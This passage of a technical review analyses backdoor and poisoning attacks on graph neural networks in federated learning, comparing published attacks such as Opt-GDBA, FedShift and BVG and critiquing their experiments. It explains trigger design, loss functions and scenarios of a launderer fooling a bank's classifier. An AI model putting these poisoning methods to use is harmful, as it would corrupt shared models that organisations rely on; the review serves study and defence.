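With 20 malicious clients, the combined trigger on TRIANGLES has about 80 nodes (last column of the table), while the average graph has 21. An attacker cannot rewire 80 nodes in a graph of that size, and Xu and colleagues do not explain what they did in such cases.

They may have followed Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the entire graph with the trigger whenever the trigger didn't fit. That would leave nothing of the original graph, so it would make little sense to ask whether the model had misclassified it.

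They may also have inserted the 20 pieces one after another, each on four random nodes, allowing overlaps. In a graph with 21 nodes, the chance that any one piece covers a given pair of nodes is (4 × 3)/(21 × 20), or about 2.9%. The chance that none of the 20 pieces covers the pair is $(1 - 0.029)^{20}$, or about 56%. About 18 of the original 33 edges would therefore survive, the pieces would add about 74 new ones, and the graph would have nearly three times as many edges as before. It would still have the right number of nodes, but its triangle count would be unrelated to its original label.

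This problem arises because every additional attacker adds a piece to the global trigger. Xu and colleagues could instead have divided a global trigger of fixed size. Their objection that such a division is NP-hard holds only if the pieces must meet further conditions, such as each being a triangle. An attacker with a 12-edge trigger and four malicious clients can give three edges to each client. Yang and colleagues' defence divides whole graphs with a hash function, a fixed calculation that assigns each part of a graph to a group.

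A better reason not to divide a small trigger is that the network may not learn to recognise the pieces. Three scattered edges hardly stand out in a graph that already has 33. Starting with a larger trigger and giving each client a connected part would help, though the parts would be small if there were many clients.

### Equal numbers of attackers

Yang and colleagues provide the better comparison, because all the malicious clients in their CBA plant the same trigger. They focus on generated triggers, but they also tested both attacks with random ones. In their main results, the DBA's success rate was 4 to 18 points higher. When they also varied the share of malicious clients and the trigger size, its lead ranged from 2 to 29 points. A lead in every setting is hard to explain by chance.

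How strong this evidence is depends on how many malicious clients each attack had. The tables give the same share for both, which conflicts with the stated aim of equalising the total number of trigger edges. If $M$ is the number of malicious clients and $e$ the number of edges in the trigger that each of them plants, this aim requires

$$M_{\text{DBA}} \cdot e_{\text{DBA}} = M_{\text{CBA}} \cdot e_{\text{CBA}}$$

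With four edges in each local trigger and six in the shared one, the DBA would need 1.5 times (6/4) as many malicious clients. The table compares the two possibilities, starting from the default of eight.

| If Yang and colleagues matched | Malicious clients, DBA | Malicious clients, CBA | Trigger edges in total, DBA | Trigger edges in total, CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of malicious clients | 8 | 8 | 32 | 48 |
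| The total number of edges, with eight clients in the CBA | 12 | 8 | 48 | 48 |

If they matched the number of clients, as the tables indicate, the DBA did better even though its clients planted smaller triggers. That would be good evidence for the DBA, because both attacks had the same number of attackers and the same amount of poisoned data. If they matched the edges instead, the DBA had 12 attackers against eight and poisoned 50% more graphs. The comparison would then favour the DBA, though much less than in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where it always had at least twice as many attackers.

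If Yang and colleagues did count test graphs that were already in the target class, this would hide part of the difference between the attacks. Suppose the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test graphs, and that its graphs keep their label equally often under both attacks. The gap they report is then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{all}} = (1 - \pi)\,\text{gap}_{\text{other}}$$

If half the test graphs belong to the target class, leads of 4 to 18 points over the whole test set correspond to leads of 8 to 36 points on graphs from other classes, which are the ones an attacker wants misclassified.

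The trigger inserted at test time can affect the comparison just as much. Yang and colleagues tested their random-trigger DBA with a small and a large global trigger. The large one raised both ends of the range of success rates by around 20 points, more than the DBA's largest lead in the main results. If a comparison used a larger trigger for one attack than for the other, the attack with the larger trigger could lead by this much even if splitting had no effect.

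No experiment can make a DBA and a CBA equal in every respect. Suppose four malicious clients each poison the same number of graphs and the complete trigger has 12 edges.

| Attack | Edges each client plants in a graph | Edges inserted at test time |
|---|---|---|
| DBA in which each client plants a different quarter | 3 | 12 |
| CBA in which all clients plant the complete trigger | 12 | 12 |
| CBA in which all clients plant the same quarter | 3 | 3 |

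A DBA that only matched a CBA with the complete trigger would still be useful to the attacker, because it would make a quarter of the changes to each training graph. It would be harder to find in the training data but no stronger. If a DBA beat a CBA that used only one quarter of the trigger, the DBA's larger trigger at test time might explain the difference. The tester could check this by also testing the DBA with a single quarter. If the DBA still did better, the most likely reason would be the variety of its triggers during training, since everything else would be the same.

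### Where the attackers are in the network

All these comparisons assume a central server that gives the malicious clients' models the same weight wherever the clients are. In decentralized federated learning, there is no such server, and clients exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network. *Towards Distributed Backdoor Attacks with Network Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the DBA to this setting and found that its success depended on where in the network the attackers were. The paper does not study GNNs, but a similar problem would arise for them. In a federation of 20 banks, for example, four malicious members might all exchange models with the same few neighbours, or they might be spread across the whole network. Even with the same triggers and poisoned data, an honest bank at the far end of the network could receive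 much more of the backdoor in one case than in the other.

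## Triggers fitted to each graph

A random trigger looks much the same in every graph that a malicious client poisons. Opt-GDBA, the main attack of Yang and colleagues (2024), instead chooses the trigger's location and shape for each graph. It usually succeeds far more often than the random triggers of Xu and colleagues. However, the attacker adjusts the triggers to suit the model while also training the model to respond to them, which makes it harder to tell how much of the success comes from the poisoning.

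### How Opt-GDBA designs a trigger

A malicious client's generator scores each graph's nodes by their connections and features, places the trigger on the highest-scoring nodes, and then generates the trigger's edges and features. Because each client trains its generator on its own data, triggers differ between clients as well as between graphs.

In one variant of the attack, the attacker fixes the number of trigger nodes, and in the other, the generator chooses it for each graph. Suppose six nodes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A trigger fixed at four nodes includes the one that scored 0.3, whereas the generator could stop at three. Fixed sizes make attacks easier to compare, but four nodes are 40% of a ten-node graph and only 1% of a 400-node graph.

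In simplified form, the loss on the triggered graphs of client $i$ is

$$L_i(\theta, \omega_i) = \sum_{x \in B_i} \ell\big(f_\theta(x \oplus \Delta_{\omega_i}(x)),\, y_t\big)$$

where $B_i$ is the set of graphs the client poisons, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\Delta_{\omega_i}(x)$ is the trigger that a generator with weights $\omega_i$ designs for graph $x$. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for inserting the trigger, and $y_t$ is the target label. When the client trains the model, it lowers this loss by changing $\theta$, while also fitting its clean graphs. When it trains the generator, it holds $\theta$ fixed and lowers the same loss by changing $\omega_i$.

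Opt-GDBA alternates between the first step, which alone would be an ordinary backdoor attack, and the second, which alone would be a search for adversarial examples. Alternating helps the backdoor survive averaging. Suppose local training raises the model's probability for the target label from 20% to 70%, and averaging with honest clients lowers it to 35%. A client with a fixed trigger has to continue from 35%, while a client with a generator can look for a trigger that already gets 50% from the averaged model and train from there.

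### Results against random triggers

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. They used 40 clients for each dataset except MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds, for which they used 20. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and each poisoned half of its graphs, so about 10% of the training graphs carried a trigger. On MUTAG, this meant each malicious client poisoned only four or five graphs. The classifier was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the representations of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them.

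Opt-GDBA's attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% on almost all the datasets, and clean accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level without an attack. On BITCOIN, Opt-GDBA reached 99% ASR, compared with 63% for a distributed attack with random triggers. On the protein dataset DD, its two variants reached 86% and 78%, compared with 40% for the random-trigger attack.

Part of this lead comes from the size of the random trigger. The 63% and 40% figures match the smaller of the two global triggers that Yang and colleagues tried. The larger one had success rates of 58% to 85%, so Opt-GDBA would still lead it by at least 14 points on BITCOIN, but by at most 28 on DD.

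The way Yang and colleagues counted test graphs could have the opposite effect. DD's smaller class makes up 41% of its graphs. If that was the target class and they included it in the test, the random trigger's 40% rate might reflect no effect at all, and Opt-GDBA's rates would correspond to about 63% and 76% on graphs from the other class.

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the triggered graphs resembled the originals. Similarity scores were high on most datasets but only about 0.55 on BITCOIN, where the attack succeeded most clearly. The low score is likely due to small graphs. The Bitcoin graphs in earlier centralized experiments by Zhang, Jia and colleagues averaged 11.5 nodes, so a four-node trigger would cover about a third of such a graph.

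Later work on centralized training makes stealth part of the generator's objective. *Stealthy yet Effective* (Wang et al., 2025) trains triggers for graph classification against networks that detect anomalies in structure and features, and it leaves the training labels unchanged. Opt-GDBA, by contrast, relabels the graphs it poisons, so an inspector could notice that a graph does not match its label even if the trigger looked ordinary.

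### Reruns by other researchers

In *MULTIKD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran Opt-GDBA to test their own defence. They used ten clients, selected five per round and poisoned half of the affected clients' graphs. The triggers had 30% as many nodes as an average graph. They also adapted UGBA, the node-classification attack whose generated features resemble those of the attacked node. Without a defence, the success rates were as follows:

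| Dataset | Random subgraph | UGBA | Opt-GDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 24% | 74% | 82% |
| NCI1 | 32% | 89% | 80% |
| DD | 31% | 99% | 79% |
| AIDS | 25% | 90% | 45% |

Opt-GDBA again beat random triggers by a wide margin on the first three datasets, and its result on DD was close to the original one. But UGBA did better on three of the four datasets, even though it was not designed for federated learning. Generating the trigger seems to help a great deal, but Opt-GDBA's particular method of generating it may not.

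*Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates for Opt-GDBA under harder conditions. Each malicious client poisoned only 10% of its graphs, triggers covered 10% of the nodes, and the classifier was a graph attention network. The table gives the ASR with 20% of clients malicious, then with 5%.

| Dataset | Random | GTA | Opt-GDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD (proteins) | 1% / 2% | 6% / 2% | 3% / 9% |
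| NCI109 (compounds) | 48% / 18% | 98% / 29% | 84% / 33% |
| Mutagenicity (compounds) | 38% / 6% | 99% / 56% | 56% / 8% |
| FRANKENSTEIN (compounds) | 31% / 17% | 100% / 28% | 85% / 25% |
| Eth-Phish&Hack (Ethereum accounts) | 5% / 4% | 99% / 49% | 16% / 4% |
| Gossipcop (spread of news stories) | 79% / 14% | 100% / 83% | 94% / 36% |

With 20% of the clients malicious, Opt-GDBA did worse on every dataset than GTA, an older attack from centralized training that also generates its triggers. On DD, Opt-GDBA scored 3%, compared with around 80% in the other two papers. The lower poisoning rate could explain the gap, but the three papers also use different models and trigger sizes, so their tables don't isolate the cause.

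Reducing the malicious share of clients from 20% to 5% also weakens the attack in two ways. Liu, Li and colleagues kept four malicious clients (two on DD) and added honest ones, so the federation grew from 20 clients to 80, and the attackers' updates count for less in the average. If the clients share the dataset equally, each attacker also has a quarter as many graphs to train on, and the poisoned share of all training data falls from 2% to 0.5%.

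### Placement, shape or a fit to the finished model

A fitted trigger could outperform a random one because it is in a better place, because it has a better shape, or because the attacker designs a new one for each test graph. Placement made a large difference to random triggers on Twitter graphs in centralized training. Moving generated triggers to random nodes, with nothing else changed, would measure how much placement matters for them. Inserting the same generated trigger into every test graph would measure the effect of fitting triggers to each graph. If that single trigger worked almost as well as the individually fitted ones, the attacker would not need a generator at test time.

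The fit to the finished model raises a harder problem. The usual clean-model baseline, which reuses the same trigger, is too low for a fitted one. The attacker designed the trigger to exploit the poisoned model's weaknesses, and an honest model may have different ones that the generator would also have found. A fair baseline lets the attacker train a new generator on the honest model:

$$\text{effect of poisoning} = \text{ASR}(f_b, \Delta_b) - \text{ASR}(f_c, \Delta_c)$$

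Here $f_b$ is the poisoned model and $f_c$ the clean one. The same method, with the same effort, fits triggers $\Delta_b$ to $f_b$ and $\Delta_c$ to $f_c$. If a generator's triggers succeed on 95% of graphs when fitted to the poisoned model and 90% when fitted to the clean one, the poisoning has added only 5 points. This is true even if the triggers fitted to the poisoned model succeed on just 20% of graphs when tested on the clean one.

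*NI-GDBA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack close to this baseline. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it trains a generator on clean data to exploit the global model's natural weaknesses and does not alter the training data. In experiments by Liu, Li and colleagues, it succeeded on 99% to 100% of graphs from FRANKENSTEIN, Eth-Phish&Hack and Gossipcop, whatever the share of malicious clients, so an attacker who can search the finished model for weaknesses has little need for a backdoor on those datasets.

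### FedShift, which hides first and searches later

Liu, Li and colleagues designed the FedShift attack to combine both methods. They argue that relabelled graphs with conspicuous triggers produce a signal that honest clients dilute and defences can detect. FedShift therefore uses milder poisoning during training and searches for an effective perturbation afterwards.

Before training, each malicious client does the following:

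1. It trains a model on its own data and picks graphs outside the target class that this model classifies correctly, preferring those least like the target class.
2. In each graph, it selects the nodes with the highest clustering coefficient, which is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other.
3. It trains a generator that changes these nodes' features but adds and removes no edges. The change is called the shifter.
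4. It puts the altered graphs back into its training data with their original labels.

The generator minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_1\big(1 - \cos(v, c)\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{homo}} + \lambda_3\, \ell\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

The first term draws $v$, the model's representation of the altered graph $x'$, towards $c$, the centre of the nearest cluster of target-class graphs. The second penalises differences between the features of connected nodes. The third is the loss for the true label $y$, which penalises the generator for moving the graph into the target class.

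Suppose each representation is a direction on a compass. An ordinary graph points to 0°, the target class is at 90°, and the model's prediction changes at 45°. The shifter turns the graph to 40°, which reduces the first term from 1 to about 0.36 without changing the label. After federated training ends, the attacker freezes the global model and keeps training the generator, now to produce the target label. The generator has to turn the graph only 5° further to change the prediction, instead of 45°. Finally, the malicious clients combine their perturbations in one graph.

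The table compares FedShift with NI-GDBA. *NI-GDBA* has four authors, all of whom also worked on FedShift, so they were well placed to run the older attack properly.

| Dataset | NI-GDBA, 20% malicious | FedShift, 20% malicious | NI-GDBA, 5% malicious | FedShift, 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 59% | 88% | 71% | 85% |
| NCI109 | 66% | 98% | 65% | 95% |
| Mutagenicity | 12% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
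| FRANKENSTEIN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Gossipcop | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

FedShift hardly weakens as honest clients join, unlike every attack in the previous table. But with 5% of clients malicious, NI-GDBA comes within a point of its success rate on four of the six datasets without poisoning anything. The match on Mutagenicity looks doubtful because the two attacks have identical entries, including a clean accuracy of 74% where the other attacks left 63%, and because NI-GDBA succeeded on only 29% of graphs when 10% of clients were malicious. A copying error would explain this and would leave three close matches.

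FedShift's lead on DD and NCI109 is large, but the clean accuracies suggest that the runs differed in more than the attack. NI-GDBA doesn't poison the training data, so the model it attacks should be as accurate as one trained without an attack. On NCI109 with 5% of clients malicious, clean accuracy was 59% under NI-GDBA and 66% under FedShift. FedShift altered only half a percent of the training data, which is unlikely to improve accuracy by 7 points.

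The difference in clean accuracy also affects the paper's main score, which is the ASR multiplied by the clean accuracy raised to the power of the ASR. With 20% of clients malicious on Gossipcop, GTA had an ASR of 100% and FedShift had 99%. FedShift still scored higher, 0.76 against 0.68, because its model was 8 points more accurate on clean graphs.

Liu, Li and colleagues also tested parts of FedShift separately, with 10% of each malicious client's graphs poisoned. Averaged over the six datasets, the success rates were:

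| Version | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Shifter as trained before the federation started | 61% |
| Shifter adjusted to the global model during training | 75% |
| Search after training, without adjustment during it | 86% |
| Both | 85% |

The search after training contributes most to the final success rate, and once the attacker has done it, adjusting the shifter during training adds nothing. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the complete attack reaches only 69% on NCI109 here but at least 95% in the main experiments, and the difference is unexplained.

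FedShift's results also suggest that trigger placement sometimes matters little. A node's clustering coefficient is zero unless the node is in a triangle. Gossipcop's graphs have on average exactly one edge fewer than they have nodes, so if every graph is connected, they are all trees and have no triangles. Every node then scores zero and the ranking by clustering coefficient is arbitrary, yet FedShift succeeds on 99% to 100% of these graphs. Most molecules also have few triangles, because three-atom rings are uncommon.

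### When a backdoor becomes a prepared adversarial example

The names given to these attacks are of little help in classifying them. FedShift is a backdoor by NIST's classification because it interferes with training as well as altering the input at test time, but Liu, Li and colleagues call it an adversarial attack. NI-GDBA only alters the input, yet its full name includes the words "distributed backdoor attack".

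The classification is not enough either, because it depends on whether the attacker touched the training data and not on whether this made any difference. An attacker could poison one graph to no effect, search for adversarial examples afterwards, and still count as having planted a backdoor. A better test is to fit triggers separately to the poisoned model and a clean one, then compare how often the attack succeeds on each. An attack is a backdoor to the extent that its success depends on the poisoning, so the same method can be mostly a backdoor on one dataset and mostly an adversarial search on another.

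On FRANKENSTEIN, Eth-Phish&Hack and Gossipcop, NI-GDBA's results leave almost no room for poisoning to improve the attack, so FedShift is best described there as an adversarial attack. The results on DD and NCI109 are less clear. FedShift's advantage could come from the backdoor it planted in the model, or from starting the search with a generator that was already trained, while NI-GDBA's started from scratch. Running the search after training the shifter generator as usual, but with the training data left clean, could separate these explanations.

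There is reason to expect the planted graphs to help less than the head start. In an ordinary clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger on graphs that already belong to the target class, so the model learns to connect the two. FedShift puts its shifter on graphs from other classes and keeps their true labels. Training on these graphs teaches the model to ignore the shifter, much as training on adversarial examples makes models more robust. In the compass picture, training on a graph at 40° with its original label might move the model's boundary from 45° to 50°, so the attacker would have to shift graphs further. There is also very little poisoned data. On Mutagenicity with 80 clients, each malicious client would alter four of its roughly 43 graphs.

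A federation that discovers malicious clients can remove whatever they planted by retraining without them. But retraining would not prevent an adversarial search, which exploits weaknesses that come from honest training. Anyone who has obtained the new model can look for them.

### What the attacker needs

Experiments at this scale need only modest computing power. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran theirs, including those with Opt-GDBA, on one machine with a single consumer graphics card.

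Opt-GDBA trains its generator throughout the federation, whereas FedShift can do much of this work beforehand. FedShift's final search took 90.3% fewer passes over the data than NI-GDBA to reach the same ASR, or 98.3% fewer if the attacker had also adjusted the shifter during training. The total saving is smaller because these figures exclude training the local model and the first version of the generator. The attacker still gains if it has little time between receiving the finished model and using it.

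A fitted trigger requires more access than a random one. An attacker can write instructions for a random trigger in advance, and a launderer could follow them without seeing the model. A fitted trigger depends on the particular graph, so someone has to run the generator on that graph as it will look when the bank checks it. If other customers make new transfers in the meantime, the trigger may no longer fit. The launderer would therefore need continuing help from someone who has the generator and can see the relevant accounts.

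FedShift without adjustment during training needs less access to the federation than Opt-GDBA. The attacker could corrupt a client's data once, before the first round, and later need only the finished model. But the attacker then has to set node features to the values the generator produces. In the Ethereum experiments, this could mean changing 500 of 5,000 features on about four accounts. In Mutagenicity, the 14 features probably stand for types of atom, and an atom cannot be partly carbon and partly nitrogen. An attacker who can edit the records directly could still enter such mixed values, but a basic check of the data would reject them.

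## Attacks on nodes when clients hold parts of the data

The federated attacks described so far target graph classification, and each client has its own collection of separate graphs. Many organisations instead hold pieces of one large graph and want a label for each node. For example, each bank has its own accounts, but transfers between banks connect those accounts into a single payment network. Clients can also hold different information about the same nodes, as when a bank and an online shop have the same customers.

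### How far a trigger reaches

In a two-layer GNN, a trigger affects only nodes within two edges of it. The number of affected nodes depends on whether the attacker attaches new nodes to the target or changes the target's own features.

Suppose every account in a network has ten neighbours and the network has no cycles. If a launderer attaches a new account to account X, the new account is one edge from X and two edges from X's neighbours, so it can affect 11 existing accounts. If the launderer instead changes X's own features, the change can also reach the neighbours' other neighbours, for a total of 1 + 10 + 90 = 101 accounts.

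The effect weakens quickly with distance. If both rounds average each account's numbers with its neighbours', X's original features make up 9% of X's final representation, 1.7% of each neighbour's and 0.8% of the representation of an account two edges away. Most of the information in even X's representation comes from other accounts, which is why a node with many clean neighbours is hard to attack.

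When clients divide a graph by its nodes, they usually lose the edges between one client's nodes and another's. If the clients are banks, for example, a trigger at one bank can't reach another bank's accounts through message passing, so the backdoor can spread only through the averaged model weights.

Missing edges can also make a trigger stronger. The citation network Cora has 2,708 papers and 5,278 edges, so a paper has about four neighbours on average. Dividing the papers at random among five clients leaves only about a fifth of the edges within a single client, which reduces the average to 0.8 neighbours. If a model averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, one attached trigger node contributes a sixth of the result for a paper with four other neighbours, but half for a paper with none. Experiments on randomly divided graphs may therefore overstate how easily a trigger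 can control a well-connected node.

### Counting successes and nearby damage

In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measure the attack success rate (ASR) on a tenth of the nodes, all with triggers, and clean accuracy on another tenth without triggers.

Neither figure shows what a trigger does to the clean nodes around it. A matching measure would take the set $Q$ of untriggered nodes within the trigger's reach and compare the model's accuracy on them before and after the attacker inserts the trigger:

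$$\text{Damage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{u \in Q}\Big(\mathbf{1}\left[f_b(u; G) = y_u\right] - \mathbf{1}\left[f_b(u; G + \Delta) = y_u\right]\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $G + \Delta$ is the graph with the trigger, and $y_u$ is the true label of node $u$. Both terms use the same backdoored model $f_b$, whereas the clean accuracy drop compares two different models.

Suppose the model labels nine of a target's ten neighbours correctly before the attack and six afterwards. The damage is 30 percentage points, but in a test set of 1,000 nodes, the three extra errors lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. A bank might notice that several accounts around one customer had changed labels at once. But if those accounts also belonged to the launderer, the launderer would benefit from the extra errors.

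Poisoned nodes can also affect their neighbours during training. Xia and colleagues poison nodes with few edges so that fewer clean nodes receive altered features.

### What Bkd-FedGNN tested

*Bkd-FedGNN*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers both node and graph classification. It divides an attack into trigger generation, which produces the subgraph, and trigger injection, which places it in the data, so an experimenter can combine any kind of trigger with any way of placing it.

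Some of the triggers are universal, meaning the attacker generates them without looking at the data. These include purely random subgraphs, Watts–Strogatz graphs (rings with a few rewired edges), Barabási–Albert graphs (which have a few highly connected hubs) and random regular graphs (in which every node has the same number of edges). The others are adaptive triggers from GTA and UGBA, which fit the trigger to each input. The attacker places triggers on random nodes, nodes with many edges, or nodes with high clustering scores.

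The seven networks for node classification are three citation networks, two co-author networks and two networks of products that Amazon customers bought together. With three types of GNN, five types of trigger and three positions, they give 7 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 315 configurations. The six graph classification datasets give another 270. The remaining 1,140 configurations change one factor at a time from its default, so they can't show, for example, whether a large trigger helps the attack more when there are many malicious clients.

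By default, all five clients take part in every round, and one of them is malicious and poisons 10% of its data. The table summarises the effects on ASR that Liu and colleagues describe in their main text.

| Factor | Values tested | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Random or uneven split | Higher with a random split | Higher with a random split for GCN, with an uneven one for GAT and GraphSAGE |
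| Malicious clients | 1 to 5 of 5 | More clients raise it for GCN and GAT, lower it for GraphSAGE | More clients raise it for GAT and GraphSAGE, lower it for GCN |
| Start of poisoning | First round to halfway | Lower with a later start | Lower with a later start |
| Overlap between clients' nodes | 10% to 50% | Higher with more overlap | Not applicable |
| Trigger size | 3 to 10 nodes, or 10% to 50% of an average graph | Larger triggers raise it for GCN, lower it for GAT and GraphSAGE | Larger triggers raise it |
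| Trigger type | Universal or adaptive | Adaptive higher on most models | Universal higher |
| Trigger position | Random, many edges, or clustered | Random lowest | Random lowest for GCN, highest for GAT and GraphSAGE |
| Poisoning rate | 10% to 50% | Slightly lower with more poisoning | Higher with more poisoning |

The type and position of the trigger mattered most in graph classification. A Watts–Strogatz trigger on clustered nodes reached an ASR of 82.24%, the highest for GCN in the main results, while GTA's triggers at random positions reached about 14%. In node classification, most attacks exceeded 90% with three trigger nodes, which left little room for any factor to raise the ASR. Liu and colleagues found that trigger size had minimal effect on most node datasets.

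They conclude that node classification is more vulnerable, but this holds only for malicious clients. On honest clients, they cite an attack success rate of 61.86% for graph classification and 24.52% for node classification. An attacker targeting honest clients would therefore prefer the graph task, although ordinary misclassification probably accounts for some of the higher figure.

Random splits may have made node attacks more successful because they left nodes with fewer clean neighbours to dilute a trigger's effect. For the uneven split, Liu and colleagues used the Louvain method, which keeps densely connected groups of nodes together, so clients retain more of the original edges. They did not test this explanation, but they could do so by removing edges from the Louvain groups until nodes had as few neighbours as under the random split.

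Overlap does the opposite by giving clients some nodes in common. Liu and colleagues suggest that these shared nodes help spread the backdoor to honest clients. But the ASR in the table covers only malicious clients, so it can't confirm this, and the effect of overlap was inconsistent on the other datasets. Accuracy on clean nodes mostly rose with overlap, perhaps because each client had more data to train on.

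### Conflicts within the benchmark and with earlier work

Some of these conclusions change in Liu and colleagues' appendix, which covers more datasets. Adding malicious clients usually lowered the ASR in node classification and raised it in graph classification. A higher poisoning rate raised the ASR on most datasets for both tasks.

Liu and colleagues added a list of takeaways to the version published at the ECML PKDD conference in 2025, but it simplifies their results, so the results for each task are a safer guide. One takeaway is that uneven data make a federation more susceptible, although the reverse was true in their node experiments. Another is that adaptive triggers succeed more often, although universal triggers did better in graph classification.

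The benchmark provides little evidence about distributed attacks, as Xu and colleagues use the term, because it has one malicious client by default, and when there are several, each attacks independently. Liu and colleagues name cooperation between attackers as an open problem.

Some of the graph-level findings agree with earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which larger triggers and higher poisoning rates also raised the ASR. The findings on trigger position agree less well with Zhang, Jia and colleagues' centralized experiments on Twitter graphs, where triggers on tightly connected nodes did much worse than triggers on random ones.

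The results conflict most on adaptive triggers. In the federated experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, generated triggers beat random subgraphs on all four datasets, three of which the benchmark also uses in the same form. They also tested the Motif attack, which chooses its subgraph by how often small patterns occur in the data. Its ASR was 78% on PROTEINS, 68% on NCI1, 65% on DD and 38% on AIDS, compared with 24% to 32% for random subgraphs. Choosing a good subgraph shape can therefore raise ASR a great deal, even without a trigger generator.

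That doesn't explain why GTA did so badly in the benchmark. Neither does the choice of model, because universal triggers also did better on honest clients. The benchmark may have tested a weakened version of GTA, if its code follows the formula that Liu and colleagues give for the attacker's objective. In that formula, the trigger changes only the graph's edges, whereas GTA normally generates node features as well.

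### FGLBA fits the trigger to a node's neighbourhood

*FGLBA* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on federated node classification in which the malicious clients cooperate. A generator produces a trigger for each target node from the node's features and neighbourhood. The attackers alternate between improving the generator and training their local models, much as in Opt-GDBA. They also optimise the local models together so that the server's defences don't detect them.

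A target's clean neighbours dilute the trigger. Suppose the target and all its neighbours have a feature value of 0, the GNN averages the target's value with its neighbours' once, and the average must reach 1 to change the label. With one clean neighbour, an attached trigger node needs a value of 3, because the average covers three nodes. With ten clean neighbours, it needs a value of 12. Using 12 everywhere would make many triggers needlessly conspicuous, while using 3 everywhere would fail on well-connected nodes. A trigger generator that accounts for the neighbourhood can choose a suitable value for each target.

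Lu and colleagues report that FGLBA outperformed all the attacks they compared it with on four real-world datasets and bypassed six defences. The attack assumes more access than data poisoning, because several malicious clients must coordinate throughout training and control how their local models train as well as the data used.

### Clients with different features of the same nodes

In vertical federated learning, the clients share a list of nodes but hold different features, and often different edges, for those nodes. For example, a bank might know its customers' transactions and whether they repaid their loans, a social network might know their friends, and an online shop might know their purchases. The party with the labels, here the bank, is called the active party. The others are called passive parties and don't see the labels.

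There is no averaging of models in this arrangement. Each party keeps its own GNN, called a bottom model, and the active party also has a top model that makes the final prediction. One training step works as follows:

1. Each party's bottom model turns its own features and edges into a short list of numbers, or embedding, for every node.
2. The parties send their embeddings to the active party.
3. The top model combines the embeddings, predicts the labels, and the active party computes the loss.
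4. The active party updates the top model and sends back gradients, which show how a change in each embedding would change the loss.
5. Each party uses these gradients to update its bottom model.

A malicious passive party can't relabel nodes, because it has no labels. But its embedding is part of the input for every prediction, so honest parties can't dilute it by averaging, as they can with a malicious client's weights. The attacker can also trigger the backdoor alone, by altering its own records about a customer.

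### BVG needs four labeled nodes

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, show that one malicious passive party can plant a backdoor if it knows four nodes in the target class, even if it knows nothing else about the other parties' data or models. The online shop, for example, would need to know four customers whom the bank considers creditworthy, and it might buy this information.

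The attacker can't attach new nodes, because all parties work from the same list. Their attack, BVG, therefore adds small changes to the features of the target node and of its neighbours, with a separate change for each distance from the target. The attacker develops this trigger during training by adding it to the four known nodes and using the gradients that the active party sends back:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

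Here $\delta_t$ is the trigger at step $t$ and $L$ is the loss for the target label. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each feature should move, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits each feature's total change to $\epsilon$. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a feature that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after five steps.

The attacker does not need to relabel the four nodes because they already have the target label. The active party trains the model to fit these labels and returns gradients, which the attacker uses to make the trigger more typical of the target class. The attacker then uses the same trigger on any other node.

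With so few examples, the backdoor can work after one pass through the data and fail after the next. The attacker can't see the model's predictions, so it checks whether its embeddings of triggered nodes resemble one another:

$$E = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

where $H_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ and $n$ is the number of triggered nodes. If $E$ is above a threshold, the attacker updates its model and the trigger. Otherwise it keeps the previous versions of both. Refusing an update in this way interferes with the training procedure, so BVG is a form of model poisoning as well as data poisoning, although the attacker sends embeddings and receives gradients like any other party.

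In the main experiments, two parties each held half of the features and half of the edges. The datasets were PubMed, Cora and Cora_ml, a related citation network. BVG's ASR was between 99.1% and 100% with all three types of GNN. The table uses results with GCN to compare BVG with other attacks that Yang, Chen and colleagues ran or adapted.

| Dataset | Copy the features of target-class nodes | Simple feature trigger | VILLAIN | BVG |
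|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 36.5% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Cora_ml | 38.1% | 74.8% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| PubMed | 81.9% | 88.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

VILLAIN, which puts the trigger directly into the embedding, comes close to BVG. The 81.9% for copied features on PubMed is misleading because that model's accuracy on clean nodes was only 32%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The model may have assigned the target label to most nodes whether or not they had a trigger.

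Accuracy under BVG was 65% on Cora, 77% on Cora_ml and 71% on PubMed, about the same as or higher than under the simple feature trigger. The comparison includes no model trained without an attack, so it doesn't show how much BVG lowers accuracy. It also doesn't test BVG's trigger search on a cleanly trained model. GF, an existing adversarial attack that Yang, Chen and colleagues adapted to aim at the target label, succeeded on 24% to 51% of nodes with GCN. This suggests that much of BVG's success depends on poisoning, but GF searches for its changes differently and might not find the best ones.

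BVG's ASR fell slightly with three and four parties, as each held a smaller part of the data. The attack still involves only one malicious party, so it isn't a distributed backdoor attack. The experiments didn't test whether two passive parties could do better with a trigger split between their features.

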